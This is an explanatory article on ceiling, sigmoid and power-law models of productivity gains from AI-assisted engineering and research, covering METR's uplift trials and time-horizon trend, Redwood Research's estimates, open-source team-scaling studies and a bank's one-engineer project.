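# Sigmoid and ceiling models of the gains from AI-assisted engineering and research

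## What is measured when AI speeds up engineering and research

Programmers and scientists now hand much of their work to AI systems, which write code, run tests and carry out experiments. How much this raises their output depends on the returns curve, which shows how output changes as one input, such as the number of engineers or AI agents, grows while the others stay fixed. In a ceiling model, the curve flattens towards a level that output cannot exceed, however much of that input is added. A sigmoid model also has a ceiling, but its curve is S-shaped because output rises slowly at first, then faster, before levelling off. In other models, output keeps growing without limit, even if more and more slowly. The choice of model matters to a firm deciding how many engineers or agents to pay for. It also matters for forecasts of AI progress, because AI companies use their existing AI systems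 to build the next ones.

In a note on task substitution, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes an engineer who writes four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. (A pull request is a proposed code change submitted for review before it is added to the main code.) An AI tool then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. If the engineer still spends half the day on each type of work, they now finish four documents and eight pull requests. Coding is twice as fast, but the overall gain is smaller. It is 33% for the original day's work, which now takes six hours instead of eight, and 50% for the new day's work, which would have taken twelve hours without the tool.

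Now suppose a company gives the tool to 1,000 such engineers. Their pull requests go from 4,000 a day to 8,000, and colleagues have to review each one. If the company can review and merge only 5,000 a day, it ships 25% more code, and an even faster tool adds nothing until the company frees up reviewers. Review has become the bottleneck, the step that limits output. The pass-through, meaning the share of a gain at one stage that reaches a later stage, is a quarter, because a 100% gain in pull requests became a 25% gain in shipped code. Measuring engineers individually would miss this, since each one still codes twice as fast as before.

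### Inputs, outputs and uplift

A company can add engineers, AI labour or research compute. AI labour is work done by models, and a company gets more of it by running more agents or faster ones. Research compute is the computing power used for experiments rather than for serving customers. AI labour and research compute use the same chips, so a lab with a fixed number of chips gives up some experiments for every extra agent it runs.

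People often treat four different measures as one: time on a task, code per person, software released to users, and the pace of AI progress. Code per person, counted in lines or pull requests, rises even when the code is merely longer. The pace of AI progress is the rate at which new models improve, and it needs a definition before anyone can say it has doubled. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the definition in Anthropic's safety policy. The company must observe or expect capabilities to advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's own contribution must be a plausible cause. A tool can halve the time spent on many tasks without changing the pace of AI progress much.

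Uplift is the factor by which AI raises a stated output, so an uplift figure means little unless the output is specified. METR distinguishes uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in value. For a person who divides their time sensibly, uplift in value lies between the other two. Uplift on old tasks understates it by leaving out the benefit of switching to what AI does well, and uplift on new tasks overstates it by including jobs that nobody would have attempted by hand. The table gives all three for an engineer whose day is worth the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. In the right-hand column, a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI.

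| Uplift | Pull requests 2x faster | Pull requests 5x faster |
|---|---|---|
| On old tasks | +33% | +67% |
| In value | +41% | +124% |
| On new tasks | +50% | +200% |

The faster the tool, the further the three drift apart.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines two more measures, which apply to a whole company. Serial labour acceleration is how many times faster all staff would have to work without AI to match their output with it. Parallel labour acceleration is how many times larger the company's headcount would have to be without AI to match that output. Four times the speed is worth much more than four times the people, because a faster researcher finishes a chain of dependent steps sooner, while three extra colleagues mostly cannot shorten it.

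Redwood Research wrote the piece because Anthropic had reported a fourfold productivity uplift among its staff without saying which kind of uplift it meant. Redwood Research's low-confidence guess for serial labour acceleration was about 1.55x. It estimated that even a true 4x acceleration would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast. With compute for experiments unchanged, research would go about 2.15 times as fast, but research accounts for only about two-thirds of AI progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs. The constants are guesses, and across the range Redwood Research finds plausible, AI progress would be roughly 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast.

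### Diminishing returns, ceilings and sigmoids

Returns diminish when each added unit of input yields less than the one before, but this can happen without output approaching a ceiling. If output rises by 20% with every doubling of staff, ten doublings (about a thousandfold increase) raise it roughly sixfold, and the next ten raise it roughly sixfold again. If each doubling instead closes half the remaining distance to a ceiling of 100, a team that starts at 50 reaches 75, then 87.5, and after ten doublings 99.95, with almost nothing left to gain.

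That team's gains have a ceiling but don't follow a sigmoid, because the biggest gain comes first. A sigmoid also needs an early stretch in which each addition yields more than the last, as might happen if agents are of little use until there are enough of them to split a project. Signs of levelling off therefore support a ceiling at most, and an argument for a sigmoid also needs evidence of a slow start.

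Levelling off with scale is also different from levelling off over time. Productivity can keep growing forever even if, at every moment, there is a limit to how much adding more effort can raise it. The economist Phil Trammell gives the example of a robot factory in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). However many of today's engineers join the factory's team, its productivity will not have doubled ten minutes later, because people have to find improvements, install them and test them, usually over several rounds. Today's tools therefore limit how much effort the factory can use today. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would raise that limit.

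Progress can also slow over time for other reasons. Ideas get harder to find as a field advances, so even a team of constant size may produce less each year, and a benchmark score flattens once no unsolved questions remain. A chart of a company's monthly output combines these effects with changes in staff, models and chips. To separate them, Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for the same amount of time.

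### The case for saturation

When AI speeds up only some steps of a process, the steps it leaves unchanged come to take up most of the total time, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, describes how this could happen in AI research. AI could write the code and run the experiments while people still had to devise new research programmes or operate the data centres, and overall progress would stay at the speed of those activities. The same limit applies to one person who spends four hours coding and four in meetings. If coding becomes four times as fast, the same work takes five hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.6x. Even with instant coding, the meetings would still take four hours, so the uplift can never exceed 2x.

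But that ceiling applies only when uplift is measured on the work people did before AI. In a study of its staff's sessions with coding agents, METR (2026) calculates an uplift of 2.5x for a day with the same split, because the researcher still codes for four hours but produces sixteen hours' worth of code. Uplift measured this way rises without limit as coding gets faster, whether or not anyone needs the extra code.

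More workers also take more effort to coordinate and check. Trammell bases the argument on the fact that a second factory with the same plans doubles output, while a second research team doing the same work adds no new result. A million AI researchers help only to the extent that they can plan work that does not overlap, learn from one another's results and combine their findings. Copies of one model may be worse at this than people because they share the same biases. Somebody must then check the output, and the speed of AI writing does not change how fast human reviewers can read.

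Fixed inputs can also limit the gains. If a lab's stock of chips does not grow, extra researchers, human or artificial, have to wait to use it, and Toner and colleagues list compute among the candidate bottlenecks. Buying chips solves only part of the problem. Trammell notes that a training run consists partly of computations that must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments in parallel but do not shorten any single chain of steps.

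A fixed input always reduces the gain but does not always cap it. Redwood Research's estimate holds compute fixed, and progress still rises with labour, though less than proportionally. There is a hard ceiling only when other inputs cannot substitute for the scarce one. Economists measure how easily inputs can replace each other as the elasticity of substitution. In AI research, much of the dispute is about how far more thought and better-chosen experiments can replace more experiments.

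### The case against

When AI speeds up coding and other work becomes the bottleneck, researchers spend less of the day coding and more of it on that other work. Kwa (2026) includes this shift in a model of researchers at Anthropic. The company with 1,000 engineers would likewise move some of them from writing code to reviewing it. This helps, but only up to a limit. If coding took half the day, and code is worthless without a matching amount of the other work, then freeing every coding hour can at most double what gets done.

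To go beyond that, AI has to get better at the steps it could not do before. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI starts by doing a small share of the research, which gives a boost of perhaps 20%. The faster progress yields models that can do the harder steps, and the boost grows to tenfold, a hundredfold and more. Trammell emphasizes ceilings but still expects that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. Tools that let more agents work together raise the ceiling, but it is an open question whether these tools improve as fast as the number of agents grows.

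In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland describe a hypothetical AI lab with the same total compute as a lab today but far fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects this lab to make much less algorithmic progress should expect a lab with a large number of fast automated researchers to make much more. The inference is reasonable if the curve relating progress to research labor is smooth around today's level, but it fails if the curve is steep below that level and flat above it, as it would be if a ceiling were nearby.

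Some recent evidence suggests that at least one company is not near a ceiling. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns so far that would stop progress from accelerating further. Outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Toner and colleagues also observe that when no ceiling has appeared, it is hard to tell whether there is none or whether it has not yet taken effect.

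### Why measurement is hard

The best-known attempt to measure uplift directly is still the randomized trial METR ran in early 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they knew well, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

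The result is now out of date. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and they accepted fewer than 44% of what the AI generated. They had also worked on their projects for five years on average, so AI could tell them little they didn't already know. The gap between felt and measured speed remains relevant, as does the lesson that measuring output can mislead. Tasks done with AI produced 47% more lines of code per forecast hour of work, so counting lines would have shown a gain even though the work took longer.

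METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Returning developers were 18% faster with AI (interval 38% faster to 9% slower), and new recruits were 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). But in February METR (2026) called the data an unreliable signal. More developers had declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Developers who used agents also found it hard to record their hours, because they worked on other things while the agents ran. METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimate, by an unknown amount. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals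 study* describes a participant holding back tasks in the first trial too.

Each remedy METR considered has a drawback. Shorter trials with higher pay would keep more people in the study but cost more. Fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but the original trial was novel because developers chose tasks from their real work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or not at all would reduce the number of withheld tasks but lead to more refusals.

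METR also turned to evidence that is easier to collect but tends to overstate the gains. A language model estimated how long the agent-assisted tasks of seven METR staff would have taken by hand, and its estimates implied time savings of 1.5x to 13x. METR treats these as a soft upper bound, partly because people use agents for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. The person with the largest savings also ran the most agents at once, 2.3 on average, and a trial in which tasks are assigned one at a time may miss gains from running agents in parallel. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers that spring, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times the value. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

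These errors can change the shape of a measured curve as well as its level. As tools improve, a trial loses more of the tasks on which AI helps most, so its estimates could flatten while the true gain keeps rising. Surveys of speed and counts of time saved include more and more work that takes little effort and is barely useful, so they could keep rising long after the work's value has levelled off.

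## Four curves that agree at small scale and diverge at large scale

The rival models make similar predictions while AI's effect on total output is still modest, so measurement errors matter more. Four curves recur in the debate: Amdahl's law, the CES function, the Cobb-Douglas function and the logistic. Amdahl's law and Cobb-Douglas are special cases of CES, and all three show how speeding up one part of the work changes the whole. The logistic is a general S-shaped curve that people usually fit to data without deriving it from how the work is organised.

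### Amdahl's law, CES and Cobb-Douglas

Suppose a researcher spends a share β of working time on coding and the rest on reading, planning and meetings. AI makes coding g times as fast and changes nothing else. The researcher's total output then rises by a factor of U.

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, began as a rule about computers with many processors. It adds up time. The other work still takes 1 − β of the old day, while coding shrinks from β to β/g, so

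U = 1 / [(1 − β) + β/g]

U stays below 1/(1 − β) however large g becomes, and this limit is 2 when coding takes half the day. The law holds for research as a whole if coding and other work are useful only in fixed proportions.

The CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution, relaxes that condition. Let c be the amount of code and w the amount of other work, each as a multiple of its level before AI. Output is then

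Y = [β·c^ρ + (1 − β)·w^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. If researchers divide their time in the best possible way both before and after AI arrives, Kwa shows that the gain is

U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 0 this is Amdahl's law. For σ between 0 and 1, the term containing g shrinks towards zero as coding gets faster, leaving a ceiling of (1 − β)^(−1/(1−σ)). The same function can describe other pairs of inputs, such as labour and research compute.

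At σ = 1 the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, U = g^β, a power law with no ceiling. Each doubling of coding speed multiplies output by 2^β. With β = 0.5, that means 41% more output, whether coding goes from 2 to 4 times its original speed or from 1,000 to 2,000 times. Returns still diminish, because coding must become four times as fast to double output.

The table gives the total gain for a researcher who used to spend half the day coding.

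| Curve | g = 2 | g = 8 | g = 32 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amdahl's law (σ = 0) | 1.33 | 1.78 | 1.94 | 2 |
| CES (σ = 0.5) | 1.37 | 2.18 | 2.89 | 4 |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | 1.41 | 2.83 | 5.66 | none |

The largest of the four gains is 6% above the smallest when coding is twice as fast, and almost three times the smallest when coding is 32 times as fast. A firm that has doubled its coding speed might be deciding whether to pay for tools that would make coding another 16 times faster. Those tools would raise its output by 45% under Amdahl's law, roughly double it with σ at 0.5, and quadruple it under Cobb-Douglas. The firm's results so far would be little help in choosing between these predictions, because all the curves put its current output near 1.4 times the original level.

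A ceiling can also be too high to matter. At σ = 0.9 the ceiling is 1,024 times the original output, and coding would have to become about 275 billion times as fast for output to reach half of that. At g = 32 the gain is 4.87, fairly close to the Cobb-Douglas figure. In practice, then, how far σ is below 1 matters more than whether it is below 1.

### Why early measurements fit all three

The three curves start out together because a small speed-up saves time in proportion to the time people spend on the task, however well one kind of work can replace another. If coding takes half the day, making it 2% faster raises output by about 1% whatever the value of σ. For somewhat larger speed-ups, the gain is roughly

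ln U ≈ β·ln g − ½·β(1 − β)(1 − σ)·(ln g)²

The elasticity appears only in the second term, which grows with the square of ln g. Reaching g = 32 takes five doublings of coding speed, so that term is 25 times as large there as at g = 2. (The approximation overstates the gap so far out, but the gap does widen steeply.)

Studies of programmers are usually too imprecise to distinguish a gain of 1.33 from one of 1.41. On a logarithmic scale, the interval from METR's randomized trial of early 2025 is about five times as wide as the gap between Amdahl's law and Cobb-Douglas at g = 2. If precision improves with the square root of the number of tasks, a similar trial would need about 1,700 tasks, instead of 246, for its interval to typically exclude 1.41 when the true gain was 1.33.

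The inputs to the formula are also uncertain. Under Cobb-Douglas, coding that is 1.78 times as fast gives a total gain of 1.33, the same as Amdahl's law gives at g = 2. An 11% error in g is therefore enough to make the two models indistinguishable. An error in β can do the same, since Amdahl's law matches the Cobb-Douglas gain of 1.41 at g = 2 if coding took 59% of the day instead of 50%. Errors are larger in studies that infer coding speed from the volume of code. Among ten developers in the 2025 trial who completed tasks both with and without AI, Kwa finds that AI-allowed tasks produced between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines (95% interval).

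### Why a logistic's top is hard to find early

The logistic curve has the formula

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

where L is the ceiling, m the midpoint and k the steepness. At the midpoint, y is half of L and the curve is at its steepest. A curve that follows Amdahl's law has no slow start when the horizontal axis shows g itself. On an axis showing the logarithm of g, however, it is exactly a logistic, with its midpoint at g = β/(1 − β). That is 1 if coding takes half the day and 9 if it takes 90%. An S shape on a chart can therefore come from the choice of axis.

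Far below the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator is negligible and the formula reduces to y ≈ L·e^(−km)·e^(kx), an ordinary exponential. Measurements from this range determine k and the product L·e^(−km), but not L or m separately, because a curve with twice the ceiling and a midpoint one doubling later is almost identical there. The next table shows two logistics and an exponential that all begin by doubling at each step.

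| Step | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 2,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30.3 | 30.8 | 31.3 |
| 7 | 111 | 118 | 125 |
| 10 | 500 | 667 | 1,000 |
| 13 | 889 | 1,600 | 8,000 |

At any step, a logistic falls short of the matching exponential by a fraction equal to y/L. The shortfall is 10% when output has reached 10% of its ceiling, and 50% at the midpoint. If single measurements can be off by a factor of two, levelling off becomes visible only around the midpoint. Even then the height of the ceiling remains unclear, since at step 10 the two logistics in the table differ by only a third, although one ceiling is double the other. Estimating the ceiling requires data from well past the midpoint.

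### The sigmoid fitted to METR's time horizons

This problem is central to a dispute over METR's best-known measurements. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) tested 12 frontier models on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. An exponential that doubled every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240) fitted the data well, while a straight line and a hyperbola did not.

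Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, instead fitted a logistic to 15 leading models released up to November 2025 and put its midpoint at 6 June 2025, already in the past. METR's study, by Kwa and colleagues, reports no fitted sigmoid and no midpoint, though Ge, Bastani and Bastani wrongly say that it fitted one and found its midpoint far in the future. Kwa and colleagues note in an appendix that the early part of a logistic looks very similar to an exponential, and that without evidence of levelling off it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". The first version of their paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), contains the same passage. The dispute is therefore between an exponential and a logistic with a dated midpoint.

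The logistic had a mean squared error of 27 on the data used to fit it, against 340 for METR's exponential. But METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so that a model with a horizon of seconds counted as much as one with a horizon of hours. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself, which gives the latest models nearly all the weight. Under their method, missing a two-hour horizon by 12 minutes adds about 13 times as much squared error as overstating GPT-2's two seconds a hundredfold. Their logistic also has one more parameter than the exponential. They acknowledge that the comparison is not rigorous, and they consider both a plateau and continued exponential growth plausible.

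Predictions give a fairer test. Ge and colleagues state no ceiling, but a logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the midpoint, which here falls around June 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post, gives METR's measurements from around then as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The fitted curve should therefore never rise much above three to three and a half hours.

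At least one measurement had already passed that level when the paper appeared in February 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* logs the addition of Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, but the model was not among the 15 in the fit. Its horizon was about 4 hours 49 minutes. The 95% interval, given in *how to game the metr plot*, ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, so this result alone could not exclude the logistic curve.

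METR published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February, about two weeks after the paper. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts it at around 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is very wide because few of METR's tasks were long enough to challenge the model, but even its lower end is above the logistic curve's ceiling.

By November the gap had grown. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using a task set that METR had extended with much longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months and that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A 40-hour working week is more than ten times the ceiling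 of the fitted logistic.

The original exponential forecast was also too low. Kwa and colleagues expected a horizon of 167 working hours, or one month, around the middle of 2029. Counting back at 207 days per doubling gives about seven hours for November 2026, roughly a sixth of what METR found. The data still fit exponential growth, but at a faster rate. Their paper also mentioned a faster trend among models from 2024 and 2025, which would have put the one-month horizon in 2027 or even late 2026. At the current pace, a horizon of 40 hours would reach 167 hours in mid-2027.

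Ge and colleagues' second model allows for more growth. It treats an AI model's horizon as its base capability multiplied by a boost from training it to reason step by step. Each factor follows its own logistic, with midpoints in November 2024 and June 2026. The resulting curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. METR's original line is at four to five hours then, and a factor at its midpoint can at most double, which suggests a top of around ten hours. The measurements from November exceed that too. The model is still mathematically useful, because Ge and colleagues prove that a product of logistics with staggered midpoints keeps growing until the last midpoint has passed. A series of breakthroughs, each with its own ceiling, can therefore look like a single long exponential.

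Changes in METR's methods don't explain the failed prediction. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task set in January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and most fell within the old intervals. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the series to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but it would also shift the older models' horizons, and so the logistic's ceiling.

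The November data exclude a logistic with its midpoint in June 2025, but not one whose midpoint lies some way ahead, for the reason shown in the second table. METR doesn't fit logistics to its data for the same reason. With only the left side of the curve to go on, small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes". The problem also affects other growth models. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth models to the task set METR introduced in January. The models predict held-out results about equally well and agree closely about the past, but their forecasts diverge sharply.

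The curve's shape also depends on how METR measures difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how hard tasks of different lengths are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the same models were plotted by task difficulty instead of human time, part of the earlier growth would look less impressive and the later growth more so.

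### Growth over time and growth with an input

Even a perfectly measured horizon curve would not be enough to answer the question that Amdahl's law and CES address. The curve tracks change over time, and AI companies have been increasing their chips, staff, data and own use of AI labour all at once. Suppose output rises with the square root of an input, so that returns diminish, and a company quadruples that input every year. Output then doubles every year, which looks like a clean exponential on a chart over time. If the company stopped adding to the input, growth would stop at once, even though the curve of output against input has no ceiling.

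Something like this may have happened with time horizons. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, cites earlier work which found that compute and horizons had both grown about three- to fourfold a year. Since 2024, horizons have grown about tenfold a year, which the post attributes mainly to a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from the results. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of training compute and could no longer expand so fast. METR's series showed no such slowdown up to November 2026. A slowdown would have reflected the supply of an input, and growth would still have been exponential if horizons had returned to doubling every seven months.

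Conversely, output can keep growing over time even though it has a limit at every moment, as in Trammell's robot factory. In the worked example, Amdahl's ceiling rises from 2 to 2.6 if AI later makes the other half of the day 1.3 times as fast.

METR's November results suggest that judgment could be such a limit. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The exponential trend holds for tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures of progress and found a similar pattern. The three that had sped up, including METR's horizon, draw mostly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check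 answers. If research needs judgment in fixed proportion to code, horizons on checkable tasks could keep doubling while research itself hit the ceiling set by Amdahl's law.

### Observations that could separate the curves

The most direct test is to vary one input widely while holding the others fixed. In the worked example, the predictions of Amdahl's law and Cobb-Douglas differ by 59% after an eightfold increase in coding speed and by 192% after a 32-fold increase. Even rough measurements could detect differences that large, but such measurements are hard to obtain. Companies rarely change one thing at a time, and coding speed usually rises with model quality, which may also help with planning and analysis.

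Researchers have to measure the output of the last stage of the work, because counting only pull requests would have shown no ceiling at the company with 1,000 engineers. For a software firm, that output is released software that people use, and for an AI lab it is better models. These outputs take longer to appear than code, so researchers who end a study too soon may mistake a delay for a ceiling.

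How people divide their time can reveal the elasticity much earlier. In the CES model, the best share of time to spend on coding is

s = β·g^(σ−1) / [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]

If a researcher spends half the day coding and coding becomes twice as fast, the share of the day spent on it should fall to 33% under Amdahl's law, fall to 41% at σ = 0.5, and stay at 50% under Cobb-Douglas. Total output differs by only 6% between these cases, so at this stage ordinary time records may be more informative than careful measurement of output. When coding is 32 times as fast (g = 32), the shares are 3%, 15% and 50%. Kwa applies this test to Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person and, assuming that staff still spend more than 17% of their time coding, infers that σ is at least 0.5 there.

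The test fails if people don't divide their time in the most productive way. Kwa notes that coding with AI can be fun, and that company policy or habit may also keep people doing it. A team that codes too much for such reasons would appear to have a higher σ than it does, and its managers would underestimate how close it was to a ceiling.

Managers can check which curve applies by speeding up the non-coding work a little and measuring the change in final output. If coding is already 32 times as fast, making the other half of the work 10% faster raises output by 9.7% under Amdahl's law, because almost all the remaining time goes into that half. The increase is 8.4% at σ = 0.5 and 4.9% under Cobb-Douglas. A company could run this experiment by adding reviewers to some teams and not to others.

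Repeating the experiment as the tools improve would show whether the limiting step moves. If extra reviewers raise output this year but not next year, because AI has taken over much of the reviewing, work will pile up somewhere else, perhaps in testing or in the queue for chips. Output may level off at each of these points and then rise again. A firm that fitted a single ceiling to the first plateau would have set that ceiling too low.

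## Adding people: open-source teams and one-person squads

Before AI, a software manager who wanted more output mostly had to add programmers. The computer scientist Frederick Brooks warned in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that this could slow the work down instead. Brooks argued that people and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a job without talking to one another, as in reaping wheat. Programmers have to talk, and if everyone in a team of n people must coordinate with everyone else, the team has n(n − 1)/2 communication paths. That is 10 for a team of 5, 45 for a team of 10 and 1,225 for a team of 50.

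Suppose each communication path between two people takes up 1% of each person's working time. A team of 5 then does the work of 4.8 undisturbed people, a team of 10 the work of 9.1, and a team of 50 the work of 25.5. Beyond about 50 people, total output falls, and a team of 100 does the work of one person. Taken literally, Brooks's argument predicts a peak followed by a decline, which is worse than a ceiling. Companies avoid much of this loss by splitting staff into groups that deal with each other through a few people.

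New people also need training. In one of Brooks's examples, three people have four months to finish a job, and the first month's work takes two months. The manager adds two people, and an experienced colleague spends a month training them. The training takes three person-months that nobody planned for, and the project finishes as late as if no one had joined. Brooks's law is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Brooks called the law an outrageous oversimplification, and it concerns projects with little time left. A team with years ahead of it can make up the time spent on training, so the long-run returns to adding people are a separate question.

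### Two opposite answers from open-source projects

Open-source projects are useful for studying those returns because every commit (a saved change to the code) is public, with its author and date. Two research groups at ETH Zurich used these records and reached opposite conclusions. Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, found that output grew faster than the number of developers. Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2015), in *From Aristotle to Ringelmann*, found that output grew much more slowly than the number of developers. Both groups modelled output as team size raised to a power, where an exponent of 1 means that doubling the team doubles its output.

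| | Sornette and colleagues | Scholtes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 164, with 5 to 1,678 contributors | 58 popular ones, with at least 50 active developers each |
| Output | Commits in a 5-day window | Characters changed in a 7-day window |
| Team | People who committed in the same 5 days | People who committed in the past 295 days |
| Exponent | About 1.33 | 0.14 (0.25 if output is commits) |
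| Output after doubling the team | 2.5 times | 1.1 times (1.2 for commits) |

Even the lower exponent does not imply a ceiling. It describes a Cobb-Douglas curve, on which a team 100 times as large would still produce almost twice as much.

Part of the disagreement comes from the measure of output. Scholtes and colleagues object to counting commits because developers in large teams tend to split their work into smaller commits to avoid conflicts, which inflates the count. But when they did count commits, their exponent rose only from 0.14 to 0.25, which closes less than a tenth of the gap.

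The definition of a team matters more. A volunteer who commits once in January stays on the team until autumn under the 295-day rule, but counts for only one window under the five-day rule. In the data of Scholtes and colleagues, commits per team member fall with an exponent of −0.75 as the team grows, while commits per person active that week fall with an exponent of −0.24. The number of active people must therefore grow roughly with the square root of team size, so a project with four times as many members has about twice as many at work in a given week. By this reckoning, about two-thirds of the fall in output per member comes from volunteers becoming inactive, which would not affect a company with full-time staff.

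The five-day window has a bias in the other direction, because in the week before a release more people contribute and each of them commits more. Headcount and output then rise together, even if nobody makes anyone else more productive. Sornette and colleagues propose two explanations of their own. One commit may prompt others, such as a fix for a bug it introduced. A larger group is also more likely to include one of the few people who do most of the work in these projects. If the second explanation is right, a firm that hires more people of similar ability should not expect the same benefit.

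Both sides later attributed the disagreement to the choice of projects. Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, noted that 134 of their 164 projects had fewer than 50 developers, and concluded that their result holds only up to 30 to 50 people working at once. Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, tested this by running each group's method on the other's projects. Using the method of Sornette and colleagues, they found that output grew faster than team size in 55 of the 58 large projects studied by Scholtes and colleagues. Using the Scholtes method, they found that output grew more slowly than team size in 130 of the 159 Sornette projects they could trace. The difference in methods therefore explains more of the disagreement than the choice of projects does.

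Gut and Goldman also found a source of bias in each method. They could reproduce the 2014 results only by dropping every period in which the estimated slope was not clearly different from zero, which removes periods when extra people made little difference. The other method includes each project's first months, when a few founders often upload code they wrote earlier and so look very productive. Removing both biases narrows the gap, but one method still classes 85% of the projects as growing faster than their teams, and the other 37%. Gut and Goldman did not test how much of the remaining gap comes from the length of the windows.

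Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, including Scholtes, then sampled projects more evenly in *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022). They chose 201 projects from ten size bands, ranging from 2–4 people to 872–1,711, and found that output per person fell as teams grew. According to Gut and Goldman, their results show slight gains from size in teams of fewer than 20 people and losses in larger ones. Maillart and Sornette likewise report that the exponent drops to about 1 or less above 30 to 50 active people. Both sets of results fit a curve that rises faster than proportionally at first and then flattens, like the lower and middle parts of a sigmoid, but neither shows a sigmoid's level top.

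How much the curve flattens depends on how people divide the work. Scholtes and colleagues counted how often developers changed lines last edited by someone else. Output per person fell fastest in projects where this overlap grew most with team size. When team size doubled, total output rose by about 84% in the best-scaling of the eleven big projects they compared and fell by almost half in the worst. Brooks's decline can therefore happen, but a project can avoid most of it by keeping developers out of each other's code.

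### One engineer in place of four

Another way to avoid coordination is to give one person enough AI help to do without a team. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at this at Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank. In August and September 2025, one engineer built a digital signature platform for people without an account at the bank. The platform had four back-end services and a user interface, and it had to work with the bank's older systems and meet its regulatory obligations. The engineer directed four AI agents, one to draw up requirements, one to write detailed specifications, and two to write and test code.

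The bank had planned the job for four engineers over six three-week sprints, and the lone engineer finished it in three sprints. That is 9 engineer-weeks instead of 72, an eightfold saving. The gain is smaller when measured against the team's past output. Its four engineers had typically delivered four or five features in four sprints, which is 9.6 to 12 engineer-weeks per feature, while the lone engineer took 1.8. If the features were of similar size, the saving was five- to sevenfold.

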